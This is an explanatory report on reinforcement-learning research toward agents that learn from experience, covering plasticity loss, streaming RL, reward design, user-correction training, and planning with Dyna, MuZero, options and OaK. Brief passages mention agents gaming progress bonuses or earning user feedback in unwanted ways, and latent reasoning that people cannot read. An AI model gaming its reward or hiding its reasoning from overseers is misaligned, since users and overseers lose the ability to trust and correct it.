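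That was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in the 100-category test. In the ant test with constant friction, the robot kept improving for all 50 million steps once the researchers also added a small penalty on large weights. Such a penalty often helped on its own.

How this affects very large models is uncertain. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues thought a systematic study of language models was impossible because a single training run cost millions of dollars. In a simpler test with handwritten digits, bigger networks lost less plasticity, but even the biggest lost some. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues built a task that rewards an agent for continuing to learn new predictions (*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, 2025). Ordinary deep networks struggled to keep learning. Deep *linear* networks did better, and improved with size,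 but they can represent only linear functions, which are too simple for most of what an agent needs to learn.

### Learning from each moment once

In most deep reinforcement learning, the agent stores its past steps and trains on batches of them instead of learning directly from the stream. In one large family of algorithms, it draws each batch at random from a *replay buffer*. Consecutive steps resemble one another, so random sampling makes the steps in a batch less alike, and averaging over the batch reduces the effect of any unusual one. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026) reports that nearly every algorithm in this family still keeps the last million steps.

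In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) removed this support. They ran three standard algorithms on 58 Atari games or 50 simulated control tasks, storing only one step at a time and learning from it immediately. Even with the best of 30 settings for each task, typical performance was close to random. Older algorithms designed for streams failed in the same way when they used deep networks. Elsayed and colleagues call this failure the *stream barrier*.

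Their remedy, Stream-X, rescales observations and rewards to a standard range, keeps the signals inside the network on a similar scale, and limits how far any weight can move in one step. The version of the paper that they have revised since 2024 sets the limit like this, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

v := max(βv, |u|)

w := w + αu/v

Here u is the raw change the algorithm computes for a weight w, and v is a record of the largest recent change, which fades at a rate set by β. Since v is never smaller than |u|, the weight can't move by more than α. Suppose the raw changes are usually about 0.1 and a faulty sensor produces one of 50. Without the limit, the weight would move 500 times as far as usual.

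Stream-X algorithms also keep an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of which weights affected recent predictions. One temporal-difference error can then correct several earlier predictions at once, even though the agent has discarded the data behind them.

With one setting per algorithm, Stream-X often matched the standard methods. It outperformed a standard agent with a million-step buffer when a simulated ant's floor switched between high and low friction every 2 million steps. The streaming agent recovered after each switch and was walking better on both surfaces by the end, while the standard agent's performance collapsed at the first switch and stayed poor. The experiment does not show whether the streaming agent remembered each surface or learned it again. Another version of Stream-X learned Pong on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, raising its win rate from about 45%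 to about 97%.

These agents learn from a stream that is broken by resets. Atari games end and restart. Elsayed and colleagues also trained a physical robot for 11 hours to face in a given direction, but an automatic reset gave it a new position and heading every two minutes. They have removed the replay buffer but have not yet shown that the method works without resets.

Another limit is that an agent needs a great deal of experience if it discards each step after one update, as Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) point out in a follow-up paper, *Squeezing More from the Stream*. They got more out of each step by also training the network to predict its own future internal representations, and beat earlier streaming methods on three sets of games.

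In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) took a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk by ordinary batch training, then disabled a leg, made the floor slippery or moved the goals. Learning from the stream raised success rates by up to 90% over the fixed policy. Continual backpropagation and layer normalisation, one of the ingredients of Stream-X, each helped in some cases. Dohare and colleagues had found that normalisation made plasticity loss worse, so the right remedy may depend on the task. When the robots had to handle objects, performance declined over time. The study measured only adaptation to the new conditions, not forgetting.

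Silver and Sutton's essay doesn't require an agent to discard its past, so an agent can record its one unbroken stream of experience and train on the recording. Panahi and colleagues reduce the storage this takes by compressing older experience into linked summaries of several steps each. Their agents matched ones with large buffers on a pinball task and twelve Atari games while using 10 to 50 times less storage. Pure streaming, which stores no past experience, has the clearest advantage on small devices and in environments that change so fast that old data misleads.

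### The big world hypothesis

Keeping a network adaptable matters more when an agent can't learn everything it needs and then stop. The *big world hypothesis*, which Javed and Sutton set out in a 2024 paper, is that this is true of many problems. Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, summarised the idea from an earlier talk by Javed: the world is so much larger than the agent that the agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. One reason is that the world contains other agents just as complex. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the related point that an agent inside its environment must be smaller than the environment and so can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. The agent has to use an approximation that suits the part of the world it is in, and revise it when it moves on. Lewandowski and colleagues give a formal version, in which the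 agent is a program running inside a larger computation and does worse than it could if it stops learning. But they measure success by how well the agent keeps learning to predict its own changing behaviour, so an agent that stops is bound to score badly. With a more ordinary goal, how much an agent loses by stopping depends on the task. Behdin and colleagues mention checkers, which a program has solved completely, leaving it nothing more to learn about the game.

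### What deployed agents do instead

Most language-model agents in use in 2026 do not change their weights as they work. They adapt within their context, which usually ends with the session. Many agents therefore also keep a file of notes, such as a user's preferences or the reason an attempt failed, and read it later. Developers release a newly trained model every few months.

Notes are more useful than critics of language models tend to admit. An assistant that writes down a user's knee injury can take it into account years later, and adding a note doesn't damage what is stored in the model's weights. This counts as learning under the definition in the essay's footnote, which includes adaptation by any means.

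But a note contains only what the model recognised as important and could put into words. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, Javed illustrates what is missing with the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet. Being told to watch their feet would not give them that skill. Behdin and colleagues also consider it an open question whether a finite context is enough for an agent to explore, or to work out which earlier actions led to a later result.

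Periodic retraining does change the weights. Behdin and colleagues accept that it can count as continual learning, but people usually decide when it happens, and performance declines between retrainings. It can also be expensive. According to Dohare and colleagues, the most common way to add a substantial amount of new data in 2024 was to discard the old network and train a new one from scratch on all the data, old and new.

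Some developers retrain their models much more often. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers update the model from users' responses every one and a half to two hours. Behdin and colleagues report that, with this approach, Cursor Tab showed 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Javed counts this as continual learning but objects that each update pools data from many users, so no one can teach the model something for their own use. The reward also covers only one suggestion at a time, so the model does not learn to pursue longer-term goals.

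The ride-hailing company Lyft has gone further in that respect, though not with a language model. Since 2021, its system for matching drivers with passengers has updated value estimates as results come in, because sending a driver across town affects which passengers that driver can reach later. Behdin and colleagues report more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

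## Where would the reward come from, if not from human judgement?

Lyft's matching system can keep learning because the company records what happens after each match. For most tasks people might give an agent, nobody keeps such a record, so language model developers have relied on people's ratings. Silver and Sutton want rewards that depend on what happens after the agent acts, although people would still supply some of the measurements.

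### Judging the recipe or tasting the cake

In Silver and Sutton's terms, an expert who scores a cake recipe without tasting the cake is prejudging it, while a report from someone who has eaten the cake can serve as a grounded reward. Suppose an expert gives a plain sponge 7 out of 10 and a beetroot cake 4, but people who eat the cakes give them average scores of 7 and 9. The expert's scores are predictions of the eaters' scores, and the prediction for the beetroot cake is wrong. An assistant trained on the expert's scores will keep recommending the sponge however long it trains. An assistant trained on the eaters' scores can learn that the beetroot cake is better.

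Prejudgement also has the advantages of being immediate and not requiring anyone to try a bad recipe. An expert can reject a recipe that would make people ill, just as a doctor can stop dangerous advice before a patient follows it. Developers could have experts rule out dangerous actions, then use measured results to choose among the rest.

Whether a judgement comes before or after the consequences also depends on which consequences matter. Someone who praises a cake has tasted it, but any effect on their health comes much later. Their praise is a grounded reward if the goal is a tasty cake, and closer to a prejudgement if the goal is a healthy diet. Similarly, a user who clicks "thumbs up" on a chatbot's advice has read it but usually hasn't yet acted on it.

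### A reward that the user can adjust

Silver and Sutton expect plenty of signals that could serve as rewards. These include costs, error rates, sales, exam results, likes and energy use. A scientific agent might use carbon dioxide levels or the measured strength of a material. But an agent built to optimise one of these would be of little use to someone with a different goal.

The 2025 proposal sketches a scheme in which a neural network computes the reward. The network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs one number. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine her heart rate, sleep and steps. If she wants to learn Spanish, it might return her exam results. She also says from time to time how satisfied she is, and this feedback adjusts the network.

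Silver and Sutton call this *bi-level optimisation*. They give no equations, but the scheme amounts to one problem inside another. Let φ stand for the network's adjustable weights, R_φ for the reward it computes, and π for a policy:

Lower level: π_φ = the policy π that maximises the expected discounted sum of R_φ

Upper level: choose φ to make the user's satisfaction with π_φ as high as possible

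Suppose a user wants to get fitter and R_φ is a weighted sum of three signals. Each signal runs from −1 to +1 and measures the change since last month, with improvements counted as positive. The assistant predicts the effects of two plans and chooses the one with the higher reward.

| | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at first | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | | |
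| Weights after feedback | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.20 | | |
| Long evening walks | +0.4 | −0.6 | +1.0 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Short morning workouts | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

At first the assistant chooses the evening walks, because 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.20 × (−0.6) + 0.50 × 1.0 = 0.50. The predictions turn out to be right, but the user is exhausted and rates her satisfaction at −0.5. One simple way to adjust the weights is to treat the reward as a prediction of her satisfaction. The error is then −0.5 − 0.50 = −1.0, and with a step size of 0.3 the rule is

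new weight = old weight + 0.3 × error × signal

The weight for steps falls from 0.50 to 0.20, and the weight for sleep rises from 0.20 to 0.38. Morning workouts now have the higher reward, so the assistant switches to them.

A wristband that records heart rate once a minute produces 10,080 readings a week, and in this example the user has supplied a single rating. This is what Silver and Sutton mean when they say a small amount of human data could support a great deal of autonomous learning.

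The example also shows that one rating can't identify which signal was responsible, so the simple rule changed all three weights. The weight for heart rate fell from 0.30 to 0.18, although the user had no complaint about her heart rate. The proposed network also takes in what the user says, so it could use a message such as "I'm sleeping badly" to help identify the signal. The simple rule also leaves out how each change in φ alters the agent's behaviour. A developer would have to work this out to solve the upper-level problem properly, and the agent may need weeks of learning before its new behaviour is visible.

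The scheme resembles RLHF more than the essay's rhetoric suggests, since both use a neural network trained on people's feedback to compute the reward. In this scheme, however, the network receives measurements of what happened, and users give their feedback after living with the results. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that one could regard the user's feedback as the agent's true reward and the measured signals as a means of obtaining more of it. The scheme leaves open the safety questions of whether an agent might earn good feedback in ways the user would not want, and whether the user could correct it in time.

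### Is one number enough?

The network outputs a single number, however many signals it takes in. Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made a different proposal, that intelligence itself can arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. For example, an agent might get +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually set up a company. They suggested that many other simple rewards would require similar skills.

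This is a conjecture, with no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. The main evidence comes from games, such as AlphaZero's mastery of Go from a reward for winning. Even if it is right, an agent that becomes clever by collecting pebbles would not be useful to someone who wants to learn Spanish. Silver and Sutton acknowledged this in 2025 and proposed the user-guided network in response.

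In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that an agent should receive several rewards and keep them separate. One of their arguments is that a weighted sum of rewards can rule out a compromise the user wants. Suppose a user wants both strength and endurance but must commit to one training programme. Weightlifting scores 10 for strength and 0 for endurance, running scores 0 and 10, and a mixed programme scores 4 and 4. With a weight of w on strength and 1 − w on endurance, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either weightlifting or running always totals at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the mixed programme.

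Weighted sums have this flaw, but other formulas avoid it. If the reward were the lower of the two scores, the mixed programme would win with 4, while the other two would get 0. Silver and Sutton's network could learn such a formula. But some preferences set an absolute priority, such as never accepting any loss of safety for any gain in comfort. No single number can represent that ordering if safety and comfort can each take any value on a continuous scale.

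Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards help an agent adapt when its goals change. The fitness assistant could rescore both plans immediately because it had separate predictions for heart rate, sleep and steps. If it had learned to predict only the total reward, it would have had to learn again after the weights changed. Animals also have separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, whose importance depends on the state of the body. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with a single reward could develop something similar internally, but they think it is more practical to design it in. These are practical reasons to use separate rewards, and they don't show that a single reward can never be enough.

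In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a more precise limit for *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action, not on history. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events, and showed that under each definition there are some tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do.

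A similar case shows why. Suppose a user is happy to do all her workouts in the morning or all in the evening, but mixing the two upsets her sleep. Let the reward be *a* for a weekday morning, *b* for a weekday evening, *c* for a weekend morning and *d* for a weekend evening. The two consistent policies earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the two mixed policies earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Both pairs have the same total, *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the consistent policies cannot both earn more than both of the mixed ones.

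The problem disappears if the reward can depend on the previous workout, because the agent can then lose a point whenever it switches. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that, for a task in a known, finite environment, either constructs a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. But they proved that even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. A developer who doesn't know where an agent will work may therefore be unable to choose its reward in advance. Several Markov rewards together can express more than one can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards characterises it, which gives Vamplew and colleagues' proposal some formal support.

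Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. Given some assumptions about how to interpret the hypothesis, a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

1. *Completeness*: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
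2. *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. *Independence*: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
4. *Continuity*: if she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same event before two possible futures multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, which may depend on the event but not on the futures.

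The first four are the standard axioms of rational choice. They guarantee a utility u for every history, and one can then define the reward for an event as the amount by which it raises u. That reward may depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom makes it possible to compute the reward from the latest event alone:

u(event, then future) = r(event) + γ(event) × u(future)

The user who dislikes mixed workout times violates the fifth axiom because she prefers a morning workout after a morning one and an evening workout after an evening one.

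The limit that Abel and colleagues proved need not apply to the 2025 scheme, because Silver and Sutton's network can take in a record of the agent's interactions. Its reward therefore need not be Markov, and the fifth axiom is not essential. The first four still matter, and some reasonable requests violate them. Bowling and colleagues show that a request to maximise one quantity while keeping the expected value of another above a set level can violate both independence and continuity. An absolute priority on safety violates continuity. A developer might approximate such a rule with a large penalty, but an agent would still accept the penalty for a large enough gain.

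Completeness excludes some goals as well. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward can't represent values that a person considers incomparable. A user may be unable to say how many years of healthy knees would compensate her for giving up running, but the network will trade one off against the other at some rate.

### Delay, noise and many causes

A reward can describe a goal perfectly and still be very slow to learn from. Suppose the health assistant wants to know whether a bedtime reminder helps. The user's sleep varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and the reminder adds 10 minutes on average. If the assistant compares n nights with the reminder to n nights without it, the standard error of the difference is

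60 × √(2/n) minutes

For the 10-minute effect to be twice the standard error, n has to be 288. Evaluating one reminder would therefore take 576 nights, or about 19 months, even assuming that each night is independent of the others.

The user may also change jobs or buy a new mattress in the meantime. The assistant can keep these changes from biasing the comparison by choosing at random which nights to send the reminder, but then on half the nights it must withhold advice that it predicts will help. A company with many users could collect 576 nights of data in one night, but it would learn the average effect across those users, which might differ from the effect on this one.

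The problem is harder when the reward is delayed. In *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how an agent could pursue a goal like building a company, where the reward might come only after ten years. Sutton answered that temporal-difference learning would let a founder learn from signs of progress long before selling the company. But as with the Spanish exam, the agent must first learn which signs predict success, and few founders sell enough companies to learn that from their own experience.

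Developers can also reward intermediate progress. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) studies agents that answer questions by searching for information. A common training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. If all five attempts in a group fail, they get the same reward and the agent learns nothing from the comparison. The paper therefore adds up to 0.25 points for progress in finding the necessary information, so a failed search that came close earns more than one that found nothing. The bonus is small enough that a fully correct answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one. However, somebody has to decide what counts as progress, and an agent may learn to collect these bonuses without getting closer to the real goal.

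### Learning from users' corrections

In much everyday work, no program can check the result. A test can show that code runs, but often can't show that it does what the programmer wanted. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) identify this lack of an automatic check as the main obstacle to learning from experience in open settings. Their solution relies on users who correct the agent's mistakes because they are responsible for the result.

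They tested it on CodeBuddy, a tool that suggests code as programmers type. At Tencent Cloud, more than 10,000 people used it each day and made an average of 273 requests each. Echo turns this activity into training data as follows:

1. When the tool makes a suggestion, Echo records the code before and after the cursor.
2. The programmer accepts the suggestion, edits it or writes something else.
3. When the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, Echo takes whatever now stands in the gap as the right answer.
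4. A language model cuts this code down to the length of one useful suggestion, and further checks remove errors, passwords and malicious code.
5. Developers train the tool's model to produce the resulting code from the original context.

Some examples have an empty answer so that the model also learns when to suggest nothing. With too many of these, the model made too few suggestions. With 50,000 examples, the best ratio was about one empty example to ten others.

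Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the tool rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The developers kept improving their pipeline during this period, so these gains can't be attributed to any one step. Among users outside the company, acceptance was 25.01% with the earlier model and 37.55% with the Echo model, which suggests that the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's own programmers. In a separate Python test, performance kept improving as the researchers increased the training data from 30,000 to 200,000 examples.

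These are substantial gains from data that users produced in their ordinary work. But Echo trains without a reward, using supervised learning on code that people wrote or approved, which Sutton's definition of experience excludes. The programmer may also have moved on from the gap before anyone ran the code, so the training target isn't necessarily a tested result. Apart from averaging out individual mistakes, the model has no obvious way to write better code than its users do. Echo therefore addresses the limited supply of human data more convincingly than the limits of human judgement.

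Dong and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Programmers sometimes settle for a quick fix, which Echo would treat as the right answer. If a project lasts for weeks, it is hard to tell which of the agent's suggestions contributed to the final version. In creative work, there may be no single right answer.

Other developers do convert users' reactions into rewards. Cursor does this for its coding model Composer and produces a new version about every five hours. It trains on real users because simulated ones would introduce errors. But a reward shows only whether a response was good or bad. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) tries to extract more from the user's next message. The method shows the model that message, works out how the model would have answered if it had seen the message beforehand, and trains it towards the revised answer one token at a time. In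 tests on real conversations, this made the model better at following instructions without ratings or a separate reward model.

Corrections can still be ambiguous, because users often say that something is wrong without saying what they want. *LiveAsset* (2026) compares the original and revised results to infer the user's intention, then stores it as requirements that the agent can check in later tasks. Its evaluation used simulated users, so it does not show how well the method works when real users are vague.

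### Rewarding a better understanding

Sutton told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary. In his examples, a chess program's reward is winning, a squirrel's may involve nuts, and an animal's is generally to gain pleasure and avoid pain. Reinforcement learning is a way of pursuing a goal, so whoever designs or uses the agent chooses the goal.

He would, however, add a reward for an increasing understanding of the environment. He gave no formula, but one possibility is to reward any fall in the agent's prediction error. A Spanish tutor would then receive some reward for learning to anticipate its pupil's mistakes, even in a month without an exam. The reward would need to be for improvement in prediction, because an agent rewarded simply for being surprised could do well by watching random noise, which never becomes predictable.

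Patel also doubted that a reward could carry enough information for an agent to learn everything it needs in a new job, such as how a company works and what each client likes. Sutton replied that an agent learns from all its observations, not just the reward. After each action, it can compare what happened with what it expected, and so improve its model of the world even when the reward is zero.

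## How would such an agent plan and reason?

A more accurate model of the world helps an agent only if the agent uses it to choose what to do. In *planning*, the agent predicts the results of several actions and compares them before it takes one. With some invented numbers, the health assistant might choose between recommending a gym and a podcast like this:

1. *Propose.* The assistant considers both recommendations.
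2. *Predict.* Its world model predicts the user's reply and her later heart rate and sleep. It gives her a 40% chance of joining the gym and a 90% chance of listening to the podcast.
3. *Score.* From the predicted heart rate and sleep, the assistant expects a total discounted reward of 5 if she joins the gym and 1 if she listens to the podcast. The gym is therefore worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average, and the podcast 0.9.
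4. *Act.* It recommends the gym, and she replies that the gym is too far away.
5. *Correct.* With a step size of 0.25, the predicted chance of her joining falls to 0.40 + 0.25 × (0 − 0.40) = 0.30.

The gym is still worth 1.5, so with this crude model the assistant would recommend it twice more before the podcast had the higher value. A model that took her reason into account could predict a better response to a gym near her office. Silver and Sutton want the world model to predict future dialogue as well as bodily measurements. They also suggest that a language model could propose the actions or simulate their effects.

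### Dyna and MuZero

Sutton's Dyna, introduced in 1990, lets an agent learn from imagined as well as real experience. After each real step, the agent updates its policy, value function and world model. It then uses the world model to generate imaginary steps from other situations and applies the same learning rule to them.

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested this in a small maze with a reward only at the exit. Without planning, the agent learned only the last step before the exit on its first trip, and about one more step on each later trip. With 100 imaginary steps for every real one, it had usually found the best route by its fourth trip.

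The world model can also become out of date. When Sutton blocked the short route and opened a longer one, two of three Dyna agents found the new route after about 800 steps. When he instead opened a shortcut, only one agent found it. The others had no reason to go and look, so they never collected the data that would have corrected their models. The successful agent added a bonus to the reward for any action it had not tried recently:

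r + ε√n

Here n is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, and ε sets the size of the bonus. The bonus slightly reduced the agent's reward while the maze stayed the same. A health assistant would face the same trade-off with a user who refused morning workouts in winter. Unless it occasionally suggests one again, it can't learn that she would enjoy them in June.

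Dyna stored its model in a table, which is possible only if there are few situations. DeepMind's MuZero replaced the table with neural networks. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three learned functions. The first turns recent observations into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. The second predicts the reward and the next hidden state from a hidden state and a possible action. The third estimates a hidden state's value and which actions are promising. By applying these functions repeatedly, MuZero can search through many possible futures without making moves in the real game.

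MuZero's main new idea was to train the model only on what planning needs, namely rewards, values and good actions. The hidden state does not have to resemble the board or the screen. *MuZero* (2020), the researchers' article for general readers, points out that knowing an umbrella keeps you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of raindrops.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, its strength rose by more than 1,000 rating points when its search time increased from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds. In Atari, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was less accurate in Atari.

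Modelling only what affects reward, as MuZero does, could be a problem for the health assistant, because its reward can change. A model trained to predict only what affects the user's step count may have discarded information that the assistant needs once she starts to care about sleep.

### Actions that last for weeks

Sutton said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that no agent had yet learned a model and then planned with it, though he allowed that someone might find a counterexample, and MuZero is one. Javed narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions the agent has discovered itself. MuZero looks ahead one action at a time, which works for a game of Go but becomes impractical for plans that span months.

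Suppose a Spanish tutor can choose among three lessons each day. Over 30 days, that allows about 200 trillion (3³⁰) possible sequences. Prediction errors also accumulate. If each one-day prediction has a 99% chance of being right, and one error makes every later prediction wrong, a two-year plan has less than a 0.1% chance of being right throughout.

An *option*, which is a policy with a rule for when to stop, reduces both problems. One example is "practise the past tense until the pupil gets nine sentences out of ten right". The agent can treat an option as one action and learn to predict where it will end. If each option lasts about a month, the two-year plan needs only 24 predictions. Even if each prediction has only a 95% chance of being right, there is about a 29% chance that they all are.

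Planning with options uses the following update:

V(s) := the largest value, over all options o, of [r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′)]

Here r(s, o) is the discounted reward the agent expects while the option runs, and p(s′ | s, o) is the probability that the option stops in state s′, discounted for the time taken. An ordinary action is an option that stops after one step, so the agent can plan with actions and longer options together.

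Sutton and two colleagues introduced options in 1999, but designers had to supply either the options or the rewards for learning them, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Since then, a common approach has been to give the agent a subtask, such as reaching a doorway by the shortest path. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to cross two rooms joined by a doorway, and it lost one point for each step through a patch of floor on the direct route. The shortest-path option went through the patch, and including it made planning slower than using no options. An option that took account of the original reward went around the patch and made planning much faster.

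They therefore define each subtask by the original reward plus a bonus for stopping when some *feature* is high. A feature is a number that describes one aspect of the situation, such as whether the agent is in the doorway or how easily a pupil makes small talk. The agent estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of its features. For feature xᵢ with current weight wᵢ, the bonus is

(w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) × xᵢ

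where w̄ᵢ is one of the highest weights the feature has had. Small talk may do little for a pupil's exam results but become valuable before a trip to Madrid. A tutor that has already learned an option for improving it can use that option as soon as its value rises. The size of the bonus matters, however. When the researchers raised the doorway's bonus weight from 1 to 100, the agent went back to crossing the costly patch.

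### The OaK architecture

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the features and chose which ones to turn into subtasks. Sutton wants an agent to do both for itself. His design, which he presented in August 2025, is OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. "Knowledge" here means what the agent has learned about the results of its options. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) gives the core of it as a five-step progression, which might work like this for the Spanish tutor:

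1. *Construct a feature.* From the timing of a pupil's replies, the tutor forms a measure of how fluently she speaks.
2. *Pose a subtask.* It sets itself the problem of making that measure high without giving up too much ordinary reward.
3. *Learn an option.* By trial and error, it finds a way of teaching that achieves this.
4. *Learn a model of the option.* It learns that this usually takes three weeks and slows her progress in grammar.
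5. *Plan.* It weighs the option against others when preparing her for the exam.

All the steps run at once throughout the agent's life. The agent also records how useful each feature and option has been, so that it can keep the best and build more abstract features from them. At a lecture in May 2026, Sutton compared this to a baby who goes from toy to toy and tries to make one of them repeat a sound (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026).

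Sutton argues that OaK is consistent with "The Bitter Lesson" despite its many prescribed parts, because it contains methods for learning but nothing specific to any one world. He thinks the core could fit into about five pages of code.

OaK isn't yet a working system. According to notes by the blogger galtay, Sutton graded its steps in 2025 by how much progress researchers had made. Some seemed done, some needed only reliable continual learning, and some seemed easy but had to wait for the others. The remaining steps had many ideas behind them but no specific proposal. In the 2026 lecture, Sutton named two missing pieces, continual learning in deep networks and a way to generate new features from existing ones. "We don't have it yet," he said, and gave this as the main reason he could not show large-scale examples.

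Continual learning has candidate algorithms, such as continual backpropagation. Feature generation looks harder, because the number of possible features is enormous and the agent may have to learn an option and a model before it can tell whether a feature is useful.

Several papers from 2026 work on parts of the problem:

- *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) presents AgentOWL, which learns options and a model of them together. If its existing options have stopped improving and none is good enough, it creates a new sub-goal. It still needs someone to give it the overall goal.
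- *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) defines subgoals by a few relevant features instead of complete situations. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a pretrained image model picked out the objects, so the agent did not build those features from its own experience.
- *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) derives options from the structure of the environment instead of from the reward or a designer's features. It still describes discovering options at scale as a fundamental challenge.
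- *LAGO* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. A coordinating agent splits a task into parts and gives each to a sub-agent, which it can save and reuse. Each of these options has a check on its result, but its definition doesn't include a learned prediction of that result, so LAGO has OaK's options without its knowledge.

### Reasoning without words

Most reasoning language models write out intermediate steps. Silver and Sutton accept that a model can in principle carry out any algorithm this way, since it can read back what it has written. But they think that human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought and that an agent could discover a more efficient one through experience. They cite AlphaProof, whose proofs differed greatly from those of human mathematicians. This example only partly supports their view, because AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a formal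 language that people had designed.

Work on ordinary language models hints at how such an agent might reason. In DeepSeek's R1 project, published in January 2025, developers rewarded a model mainly for correct answers, and its reasoning began to mix languages. Adding a reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

Other researchers have trained a model to reason without words. A language model normally computes a hidden state, chooses one token from it and reads that token back, which loses most of what the hidden state contained. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues fed the hidden state straight back into the model, which could then consider several possible next steps at once instead of committing to one. On a logic test that required searching through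 many connections, their small model scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% when it reasoned in words. On school arithmetic problems it did worse, scoring 34.1% compared with 42.9%. The researchers trained it on written reasoning, which they gradually replaced with hidden states, so it did not discover this way of thinking from experience.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues avoided that dependence in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Their model passes its hidden state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces each token. More repetitions improved its scores on reasoning tests, and it needed no special examples of step-by-step reasoning. These results show that reasoning in hidden states is possible and sometimes better, but not that it is better in general. People also can't read hidden states as they can read text.

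### Do language models already have world models?

Patel suggested to Sutton that a system must build a model of the world to predict internet text as well as language models do. Sutton disagreed, arguing that language models imitate people, who do have world models, and so can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel replied that you can ask a model what a user is likely to answer. Sutton did not count this as a real prediction, because the model will not change if the user answers differently.

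That reply combines two objections. The first is that language models don't learn from surprises. This is true of their weights in most products, though the models can adapt within a context. The second is that they are trained on what to say rather than on what follows from an action. This is only partly true, because text also records consequences, such as the error message after a command. But these are mostly the consequences of actions that people chose to take. If fit people are more likely to take up running, a model may learn that runners sleep well without learning what would happen if an unfit user started to run.

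The best-known evidence for internal world models comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, built like a language model, on lists of moves without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, and the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its hidden states. When they altered those states to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position. It was therefore using something like a board, rather than just repeating common sequences it had memorised.

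Large language models can also predict consequences well enough to help with planning. Gu, Zhang and colleagues tested this on web tasks in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024). Before the agent clicked anything, a language model described the likely result of each possible click, and the agent chose the most promising one. This agent completed more tasks than one that skipped this step.

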